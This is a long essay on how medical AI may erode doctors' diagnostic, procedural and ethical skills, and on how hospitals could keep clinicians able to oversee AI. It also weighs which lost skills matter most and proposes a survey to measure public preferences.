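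A reviewer who is worse than the AI on average can still help if the two make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that physicians would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did alone if they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans. In Chanda and colleagues' study, however, physicians' and CORA's mistakes overlapped. Before seeing CORA's answer, physicians were wrong on 48% of the decisions it got wrong and 27% of those it got right, presumably because some questions are hard for both. Deskilling could increase this overlap, because a doctor who has learned about a disease mainly from one program's output may make the same mistakes as the program.

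Another AI system can also make different mistakes from the first. When Wu and colleagues had models review each other's work, teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing themselves, though the results depended on a strong model as the final reviewer. If a hospital only wants an independent second opinion, a second program may be cheaper than a doctor and will not get tired.

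The argument for having a doctor oversee AI is stronger in unusual cases. Emanuel and colleagues cite studies in which physicians equalled or outperformed AI, including some that used cases with atypical features. All the models Wu and colleagues tested became less accurate when the researchers changed details of a case that should have made no difference. Wachter thinks AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases, but until then, a doctor may notice that the AI received incomplete information. Noticing this requires familiarity with ordinary cases, which a doctor might lose by leaving them to AI.

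Even Emanuel accepts that when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline, hospitals will need doctors who do not rely solely on AI. This is a reason to keep enough skilled doctors available, but it does not require them to review every decision while the computers are working.

Some people think a doctor must be involved so that someone is accountable. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an article by Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that only a human clinician can weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and take responsibility for the outcome.

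But it is unfair to hold a doctor accountable for an error the doctor cannot realistically catch. In an interview quoted in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to sue a physician who trusted an AI after it had been right 20 times in a row. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they have used as intended injures a patient.

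The law could also hold a company responsible. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, under which states would license companies to diagnose and treat patients with AI without a human supervising each case. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. A company can pay compensation and lose its licence, so accountability alone does not require a doctor's involvement. This arrangement would not satisfy Parsons and Rodman, who want the person responsible to have made the decision.

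Clinicians can also oversee a system without reviewing every output. Wu and colleagues argue that case-by-case review will become unsustainable as AI produces more recommendations, and they expect clinicians to move towards auditing systems. An audit can reveal a pattern that no single reviewer would notice, such as a program missing more tumours in one group of patients, but usually only after some of those patients have been harmed.

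Auditing a system takes clinical skill too. Before Wu and colleagues could score any AI, 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, had to rate 4,249 possible actions as appropriate or inappropriate. Moving to audits would reduce the number of clinicians who must be able to work without AI, but hospitals would still need some. Those clinicians would need enough practice to remain reliable judges of systems that may be better than they are at most tasks.

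### What law and guidance require of overseers

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires hospitals that use high-risk AI systems, which include much diagnostic AI, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The Act also requires developers to design each high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

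These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists individually, including emergency patient triage. The later date covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, so it applies to most diagnostic software.

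The Act does not define how much competence is necessary or require anyone to test it. A hospital might train its radiologists in how a program works and where it tends to fail, without checking whether they can still read a scan unaided. That training would be useful, but a radiologist who knows that a program often misses small tumours still has to be able to find those tumours.

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot enforce its guidance on AI, which is fairly general about skill. Its 2021 guidance says that appropriately trained people should use AI. Gitau explains that WHO's principle of autonomy requires AI systems to preserve clinicians' capacity for independent judgement. That requirement comes closer than the Act to a duty to prevent deskilling, because a system could weaken this capacity over several years while leaving clinicians free to overrule it. WHO does not specify how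 a hospital should measure such a loss.

### Keeping overseers able

The most direct way to keep clinicians in practice is to have them do some cases without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Both the Polish and the Japanese endoscopists worked part of the time without AI, but only the Japanese kept up their unaided detection. Alternating between work with and without AI did little to protect the skill of Volz's students. None of these studies compared different amounts of unaided work with patients, so they don't show how much a hospital should require.

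Working without AI may also be worse for patients. A hospital could avoid this by having clinicians practice on past cases with known outcomes, which would also give them quick feedback. Clinicians would need time away from patients for this, and reading stored scans would not maintain their ability to examine someone or steer an endoscope.

Another approach is for clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, so that they still do the whole task. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues compared giving clinicians the AI's opinion before they made their own assessment with giving it afterwards. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. This is some evidence that clinicians who record their judgement first still benefit from AI, but the trial did not measure whether doing so maintains their skill over months or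 years.

Having doctors record an answer before they see the AI's does not prevent automation bias either. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, yet abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where CORA disagreed and was wrong. In a busy clinic, doctors might also enter a hasty first answer because they know the AI's is coming. A hospital that bought AI to save time will also save less if its doctors still do all the work.

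Oversight is easier to measure when clinicians write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and checking for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Once the true diagnoses are known, a hospital can use these records to estimate how often its clinicians correct the AI and how often they wrongly overrule it. Collecting enough cases may take a long time, because good software makes few errors for clinicians to correct.

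Regular tests of unaided skill would reveal a decline sooner. Breast screening in the UK already has a scheme, PERFORMS, in which readers assess sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes and see how they compare with their colleagues. A test like this can identify a reader who needs more practice, but taking it once or twice a year is not enough practice to maintain the skill.

Testing clinicians only on cases without AI would also miss part of an overseer's job. Dratsch's radiologists differed mainly in how they handled wrong suggestions, and Jabbour's clinicians missed more treatments when the AI deferred to them than when there was no AI. A better test would include some cases with no AI, some with correct output and some with convincing errors. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether security staff notice them. A hospital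 could use past cases, so that a missed error would not affect anyone's care.

The pass mark would have to depend on the software's error rate. A radiologist who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct answers improves on a program that is wrong 5% of the time. If an update cuts the program's error rate to 1%, the same radiologist, with the same skill, introduces more errors than they correct. The hospital would then have to raise the radiologist's skill, limit when they can overrule the program or stop asking them to review every scan.

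## Which losses matter most

Practice takes time, so hospitals and medical schools cannot protect every skill that AI might erode. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asking "what are the skills that we need to retain?" The answer depends partly on whether people value skills only for their effect on patients' health or also think that good judgement and care are worth having in themselves.

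### Skills that patients would miss in a breakdown

On the practical view, a loss of skill matters only to the extent that it harms patients. Sparrow and Hatherley link this harm to failures of the technology, because doctors lose skill only at tasks they no longer have to do. They therefore judge whether a skill is still necessary by how likely the AI is to fail, how urgent the task is and what alternatives remain.

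Suppose the software that reads ECGs and the software that flags polyps both fail for a day. The hospital can postpone most colonoscopies until the next week, but a patient with chest pain may be having a heart attack, so someone has to read the ECG immediately. In a large hospital, that could be a cardiologist on another floor. A rural clinic may have to send the ECG elsewhere, which works only if the network is still running.

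A second AI system could also act as a backup. Sparrow and Hatherley expect this to be expensive, because a hospital has to fit each system into its records and routines, and the same money could help patients more directly. They think it would be extremely difficult to tell whether a backup is worth the cost, since nobody knows how often either system will fail. Keeping up doctors' skills also takes resources from patients, because doctors could spend that time treating them. But doctors can still work in a power cut, when a second AI system would probably be down too.

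These questions work best for breakdowns that everyone notices. A backup doesn't help when the AI gives a wrong answer while appearing to work normally.

### Skills for checking AI

If doctors are supposed to catch these hidden errors, the first skills to protect are those they use to notice and judge them. This is still a practical reason, but it leads to a different ranking. An endoscopist may rarely have to work without the polyp software, yet still need to be able to find polyps in every patient because the software misses some.

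An overseer needs more than skill. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that people in the loop may be unable to intervene because they do not understand the system, cannot monitor every step or cannot react fast enough. More practice at reading scans would not help a radiologist who has five seconds to check each one. Before paying for retraining, a hospital should therefore find out what is stopping its clinicians from catching errors.

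Wood and Rebera also argue that people can oversee AI in ways another machine cannot, because people recognise when a situation calls for something that no rule covers. They write mainly about war, where a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason not to attack. A medical system might recommend the most effective chemotherapy to someone who would rather spend their last months at home. Wood and Rebera reason that if this kind of judgement could be reduced to rules, people would probably have programmed it into the machines already. This argument is not very convincing for current AI, which learns largely from examples and can do many things without written rules. Researchers would have to test whether people or machines are better at noticing such situations.

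The case for protecting these skills also depends on clinicians continuing to oversee AI. If AI becomes so accurate that doctors' corrections add more errors than they remove, catching its mistakes is no longer a reason to maintain doctors' skills. Doctors might still need some of the same skills if the AI stops working.

### Losses that do no harm

Some doctors think worries about lost skill usually turn out to be exaggerated. In Tanner's article, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalls fearing that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. "Now, 15, 20 years later, they don't need to open the belly," he says, because the technology has improved enough for surgeons to deal with many of the complications without open surgery.

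The example is encouraging, but keyhole surgeons still sometimes have to switch to an open operation, and fifteen or twenty years is a long time for patients to wait for better technology. Hospitals could manage in the meantime because they still had older surgeons who had trained in open surgery. They may not manage as well with AI if it spreads through a specialty faster than the technology for handling its failures improves. Chehade says that people have to work towards solutions to such problems.

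Grover divides skills by how completely doctors can hand them over to software. Doctors can plausibly hand over complex dose calculations, such as those for chemotherapy, in full. Electronic prescribing systems now do these routinely, and most educators would not insist that every doctor still be able to do them by hand with a chart, as long as the systems are robust and have audits and safety checks. Grover considers finding polyps only partly transferable, although relying on software may be appropriate if it consistently helps doctors find more of them.

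Dose calculation is also fairly self-contained. A doctor who never works out a dose by hand can still learn which patients should have chemotherapy. But doctors learn other things by listing the possible causes of a patient's symptoms themselves. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes the first attempt at this list as the point where clinicians start to take ownership of a case and form a judgement. Losing a skill is therefore more likely to be harmless if it does not help doctors learn another skill they still need.

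### Skills that doctors may never learn

Hospitals may not know in advance which skills will become obsolete, so it matters whether they could recover a lost one. In an August 2026 article in *The Guardian*, Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, argue that never-skilling is the greater danger because a doctor who has forgotten how to reason through a case may be able to relearn it, but one who never learned may not. 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) summarises the article in Chinese.

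Bajaj and Sakran describe a trainee who has to list the diagnoses that could explain a patient's symptoms. In the past, the trainee might have struggled, produced an incomplete list and felt embarrassed by the gaps. A trainee who asks the AI tool OpenEvidence gets a nearly perfect list, including diagnoses they had never considered, without the embarrassment. Bajaj and Sakran think the struggle is how people learn. They also argue that earlier medical technology mostly let doctors see more, whereas AI takes over thinking that training is meant to develop. One of their remedies is for trainees to handle some cases regularly without AI.

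An experienced doctor can be much less exposed to this problem. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), the physician Rachael Bedard writes that she uses AI all the time and has become better at her job, but worries about its effect on students and residents.

People who miss a skill in training may still be able to learn it later. Many surgeons trained in open operations learned keyhole surgery in mid-career, but they already knew the anatomy and had years of operating experience. A doctor who never learned to reason through a case would be starting with less. They would also be responsible for their own patients by then, with less supervision and less time to learn.

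Never-skilling also remains unproven. When working without AI, the new Polish endoscopists who had trained with it did at least as well as those who had trained in the ordinary way. The kind of AI could also make a difference. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, suggests that software that only gives a diagnosis may let students avoid thinking, while software that asks questions and comments on their answers could help them learn to reason.

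The argument from irreversibility is stronger for a whole profession than for one doctor, who can still learn from colleagues. Medical schools waste some of their students' time if they keep teaching a skill that becomes obsolete, but if they drop one that doctors turn out to need, they may have nobody left to teach it. This is a good reason to be cautious with skills whose future is uncertain. Irreversibility alone is not enough to rank skills, though, because a permanent loss can be trivial. For example, few patients would suffer if doctors forgot how to calculate doses with a chart.

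### Skills that have worth in themselves

Sparrow and Hatherley also consider skills that are valuable in themselves, or as part of something else that is valuable in itself. Their example is practical wisdom, the ability to reason well about what to aim for. They argue that someone who left all such reasoning to an AI would be no better off. This is hard to explain on the practical view, because the AI might choose good aims.

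On this view, ethical judgement and care are the most important skills to preserve in medicine. Patients and families sometimes have to decide what treatment should achieve, such as when a family considers turning off a father's ventilator. Sparrow and Hatherley fear that as AI gets better at working out how to do things, doctors and patients will spend less time discussing what to do.

Patients may value care from someone who actually cares about them. That would give hospitals, which exist to help patients, a reason to protect this skill beyond its benefit to doctors. Sparrow and Hatherley admit that a patient could reasonably prefer a cold machine that cures them to a kind doctor who might not. But they expect few patients to face such a stark choice, because care may also have practical value. People who feel that their doctor does not care about them may be less likely to follow the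 doctor's advice.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that technology could cause moral deskilling. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) explains and criticises this argument. Vallor treats moral skill as the ability to judge what a situation calls for. It supports virtue, which also requires a person to care about doing right and to do it reliably. People acquire moral skill through habit, and to do so they need good examples to follow, motivation, emotional and intellectual resources, and enough opportunities to practise. Machines that take over people's decisions remove some of those opportunities, so people may lack the judgement they need to use the machines well.

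Vallor applied this to soldiers who might one day supervise autonomous weapons. A legitimate supervisor, Vallor writes, must have "more experience and practical wisdom than the supervisee", and people who have never been in battle may have little wisdom to offer. Vallor does not think the loss is inevitable. Technology could also help people develop moral skills, but Vallor thought market and cultural forces were not pushing it in that direction.

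Junior doctors learn partly by sitting with families who disagree about whether to continue treatment. If software has already ranked the options by what similar patients chose, the doctors may get less practice at noticing that a son is describing his own wishes instead of his mother's.

The main objection is that people bring moral skill from the rest of life. Hovd argues that Vallor's conclusion follows only if military virtue is entirely different from ordinary virtue. If courage in war is a form of the courage people learn elsewhere, a decent person who has never fought still has much relevant moral skill. Hovd also points out that democracies rely on civilians to oversee their armed forces, which would make no sense if only soldiers could judge what is right in war.

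Vallor and Hovd disagree about Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between advancing American troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. Vallor considers Thompson a model of military virtue. Hovd suggests that he developed much of this moral strength before the war, through the Boy Scouts, the Episcopal Church, and a family that valued integrity and denounced racism. Thompson also had military experience, so his case alone cannot settle where that strength came from.

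Adam Poulsen makes a broader version of the objection in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). He argues that people will need their moral reasoning for as long as they deal with anyone else. By that argument, doctors who use AI will still need theirs with colleagues, friends and patients.

The objection gives good reason to doubt that AI could leave doctors with no moral skill, but less reason to doubt that they could lose some of it. Honesty and kindness carry over from ordinary life, but ordinary life gives people little practice at telling whether a frightened patient has understood the risks of an operation. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* describes ethical judgement in the virtue tradition as formed through experience, reflection and practice with others. On that account, doctors would need to practise with patients to develop it.

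Hovd thinks the more likely danger is that institutions lose the ability to act well. It may not matter if ethical knowledge moves from individual professionals into rules and the design of technology, as long as the institution keeps it. For example, a hospital could require a second conversation before a risky operation, which would protect patients even if some doctors were poor at sensing doubt. But somebody has to notice when the rule does not help a particular patient.

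Most of this debate is still theoretical. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. Doctors may also defer to AI for reasons unrelated to skill. *Why care resists coding* cites an argument by Grote and Berens that clinicians may follow AI to avoid legal liability, even if they have little confidence in it. Such a doctor may already see that a recommendation is wrong for the patient, so more practice at ethical judgement would not help.

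### Five skills compared

The table applies these reasons to five skills. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they could change as the technology does.

| Skill | Needed if AI stops working | Needed to check AI | Harm if new doctors never learn it | Worth in itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting blood cells by hand | Low, as another analyser can usually do it | Low for doctors, high for some laboratory staff | Low while laboratories keep some experts | Low |
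| Reading an ECG | High, as a heart attack cannot wait | High while automated readings are unreliable | High where no specialist is available | Low |
| Finding polyps | Low, as most colonoscopies can wait | High, as software misses some growths | Moderate, but training with AI may not prevent learning | Low |
| Working out a difficult diagnosis | High in an emergency | High, as AI may leave out a possibility | High, as other skills depend on it | Moderate, as it involves practical judgement |
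| Telling a patient bad news | Moderate, as an experienced colleague can often step in | Moderate, as the conversation may reveal that a plan does not suit the patient | High, as doctors need practice with patients | High |

All the reasons support protecting the ability to work out a difficult diagnosis. Chest pain shows how much this skill involves. BMJ cites a study of more than 42 million visits to American emergency departments for chest pain. Only 5.1% led to a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the heart's blood supply, and more than half had causes outside the heart. A doctor who can read the ECG but considers only heart disease would be unprepared for most of these patients. Diagnosis also requires some practical wisdom, such as when deciding whether another test is worth the risk to a frail patient.

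There is almost as much agreement that most doctors can stop counting blood cells, as long as some laboratory staff stay in practice.

Finding polyps and telling a patient bad news are harder to rank. Suppose a hospital can free one afternoon a month for training. It should have endoscopists practise finding polyps without software if its main concern is oversight, or use the time for difficult conversations if its main concern is care. Someone persuaded by Bajaj and Sakran would probably give the time to trainees, whichever skill they practised. Chehade's experience suggests first asking whether better software could soon make the polyp training unnecessary.

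Being able to give bad news well has practical value. According to Sparrow and Hatherley, human contact and empathy have therapeutic value, and a patient who distrusts the person giving the news may refuse a treatment that would help. *Deskilling dilemma* also connects ethics with oversight, because doctors with weaker moral judgement may not recognise when AI advice conflicts with a patient's values. A doctor who learns about those values in conversation could recognise that a treatment is wrong for the patient even though the diagnosis is correct, which nobody could tell from a scan.

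ECG reading is worth protecting mostly for practical reasons. If automated readings became very accurate and clinics had dependable backups, few people would miss the skill for its own sake. Giving bad news is less likely to become obsolete, because some patients would still want to hear the news from a person even if AI could write a kinder message than most doctors.

### When the public's wishes conflict

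Most people in Kirchberger's survey wanted medical education to put human-centred skills ahead of clinical skills. Some experts agree. AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026) reports that two educators and an AI expert urged schools to concentrate on physicians' unique human skills at a medical education conference in November 2026. Yet people also want doctors who can check what AI does.

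The two wishes are compatible if AI is as reliable as Kirchberger asked people to assume. They also overlap, because the human-centred option included ethical judgement, which helps doctors oversee AI. The clinical option's examples, physical examination and surgery, are different skills from checking AI.

Hospitals can also divide the work. A radiologist who rarely meets patients could stay in practice at searching scans, while a family doctor spends more time learning to discuss the results. The family doctor's patients would still have access to the radiologist's skill, but they would need some way to know that the radiologist had it.

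The wishes do conflict when the same doctor has to do both jobs and has too little time to learn them. Suppose AI concludes from a patient's blood tests and described symptoms that their stomach pain is harmless. A doctor who is good at examining people may feel that the abdomen is rigid, which can be a sign of a serious infection. An excellent listener who has spent less time learning to examine patients may miss it. Physical examination is part of checking the AI here, so a medical school that cuts teaching time for it to make room for communication also weakens oversight.

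People may not notice this conflict because they can judge some skills more easily than others. Bracic and colleagues cite research in which patients' trust in clinicians was associated with empathy, communication and knowledge of the patient, and not directly with competence. Patients can usually tell whether a doctor has listened to them, but few can tell whether the doctor would have spotted a small tumour. They may therefore ask medical schools to improve the skills they can judge and assume that doctors will remain competent at the rest.

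### A survey that compares losses

Neither Kirchberger nor Wolters Kluwer asked people to weigh one kind of skill loss against another. A conjoint experiment could do this by asking people to choose between two hospitals where AI has affected doctors in different ways. The descriptions might vary like this:

| Feature | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Skill lost | Finding abnormalities on images; working out a difficult diagnosis; performing a procedure by hand; telling patients bad news; recognising when a treatment conflicts with a patient's values |
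| Who has lost it | The doctor treating you; most newly trained doctors; nearly all doctors in the country |
| Whether they can regain it | After a month of practice; after a year of retraining; probably never |
| How often the AI makes a serious error | 1 in 20 patients; 1 in 100 patients; 1 in 1,000 patients |
| What the doctor does | Makes an independent assessment before seeing the AI's; reviews the AI's result before it takes effect; takes over only when the AI stops working; explains the AI's decision but cannot change it |

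Respondents would choose between two hospitals and briefly say why. At the first, for example, the AI might make a serious error in 1 in 1,000 patients, and new doctors never learned to work out a difficult diagnosis and probably never will. At the second, the AI might make a serious error in 1 in 100 patients, and the doctor treating you has become worse at giving bad news but could improve after a month of practice. The doctor would review the AI's result at the first hospital and only explain it at the second.

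The researchers would have to keep the size of the loss constant. Otherwise, respondents might compare a slightly clumsy conversation with a doctor who can no longer diagnose anything. Each description could say that, without AI, doctors now do the task poorly for three patients in ten instead of one in ten. The losses would still differ in harm, because a missed tumour is usually worse than a badly handled conversation, and that difference would be part of what respondents were judging.

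The features in the table can combine in 540 ways. Bracic and colleagues did not study particular combinations, which researchers would need to do in addition to measuring the average effect of each feature. For example, if people mainly want doctors to check AI, a doctor who has lost the ability to work out a diagnosis should put people off much more when that doctor reviews the AI's result than when the doctor can only explain it.

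Other patterns in the responses would support other reasons for keeping skills. If people worry mainly about breakdowns, losing a skill should matter most to them when the doctor has to take over from an AI system that has stopped working. If they think ethical judgement and care are valuable in themselves, losing these should matter just as much even when the AI makes serious errors in only 1 in 1,000 patients. But respondents might also answer this way because they fear that poor communication would harm their health. The researchers could separate these two explanations by telling a random half of the respondents that patients at both hospitals are equally healthy afterwards.

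Bajaj and Sakran's argument would gain support if people consistently preferred a loss that doctors could reverse, and were more worried about new doctors than about their own. If people agreed with Chehade, they would choose the hospital with the most accurate AI and care little about which skills its doctors had lost, even if the loss was permanent. People might also care about different things in different situations. If they accepted a permanent loss of manual skill but not of diagnostic skill, for instance, no single reason would explain their choices.

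Testing for such combinations takes a large sample. Bracic and colleagues calculated that 1,500 people making six choices each would give a 99% chance of detecting an effect of five percentage points for a single feature. If people in the new survey judged 36,000 descriptions, the same number as in the full rash experiment, each pairing of a lost skill with a role for the doctor would appear about 1,800 times. The researchers would have to compare four such groups to find out whether the doctor's role changes how much one loss matters compared with another, and they could easily miss a difference smaller than about seven percentage points.

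The survey should also cover more than one illness. Bracic and colleagues asked only about a rash, which poses a moderate risk, and they acknowledge that preferences probably vary with the condition. Someone might care much more about a doctor's diagnostic skill when they have chest pain than when they have itchy skin.

Even a very good survey would measure what people care about, which may differ from what would keep them safe. To see how much people's concerns depend on what they know, the researchers could show half the respondents a short explanation of how AI can miss a tumour without warning. If that half worried much more than the other half about doctors losing diagnostic skill, the other half's answers would be a poor guide to which skills hospitals should protect.
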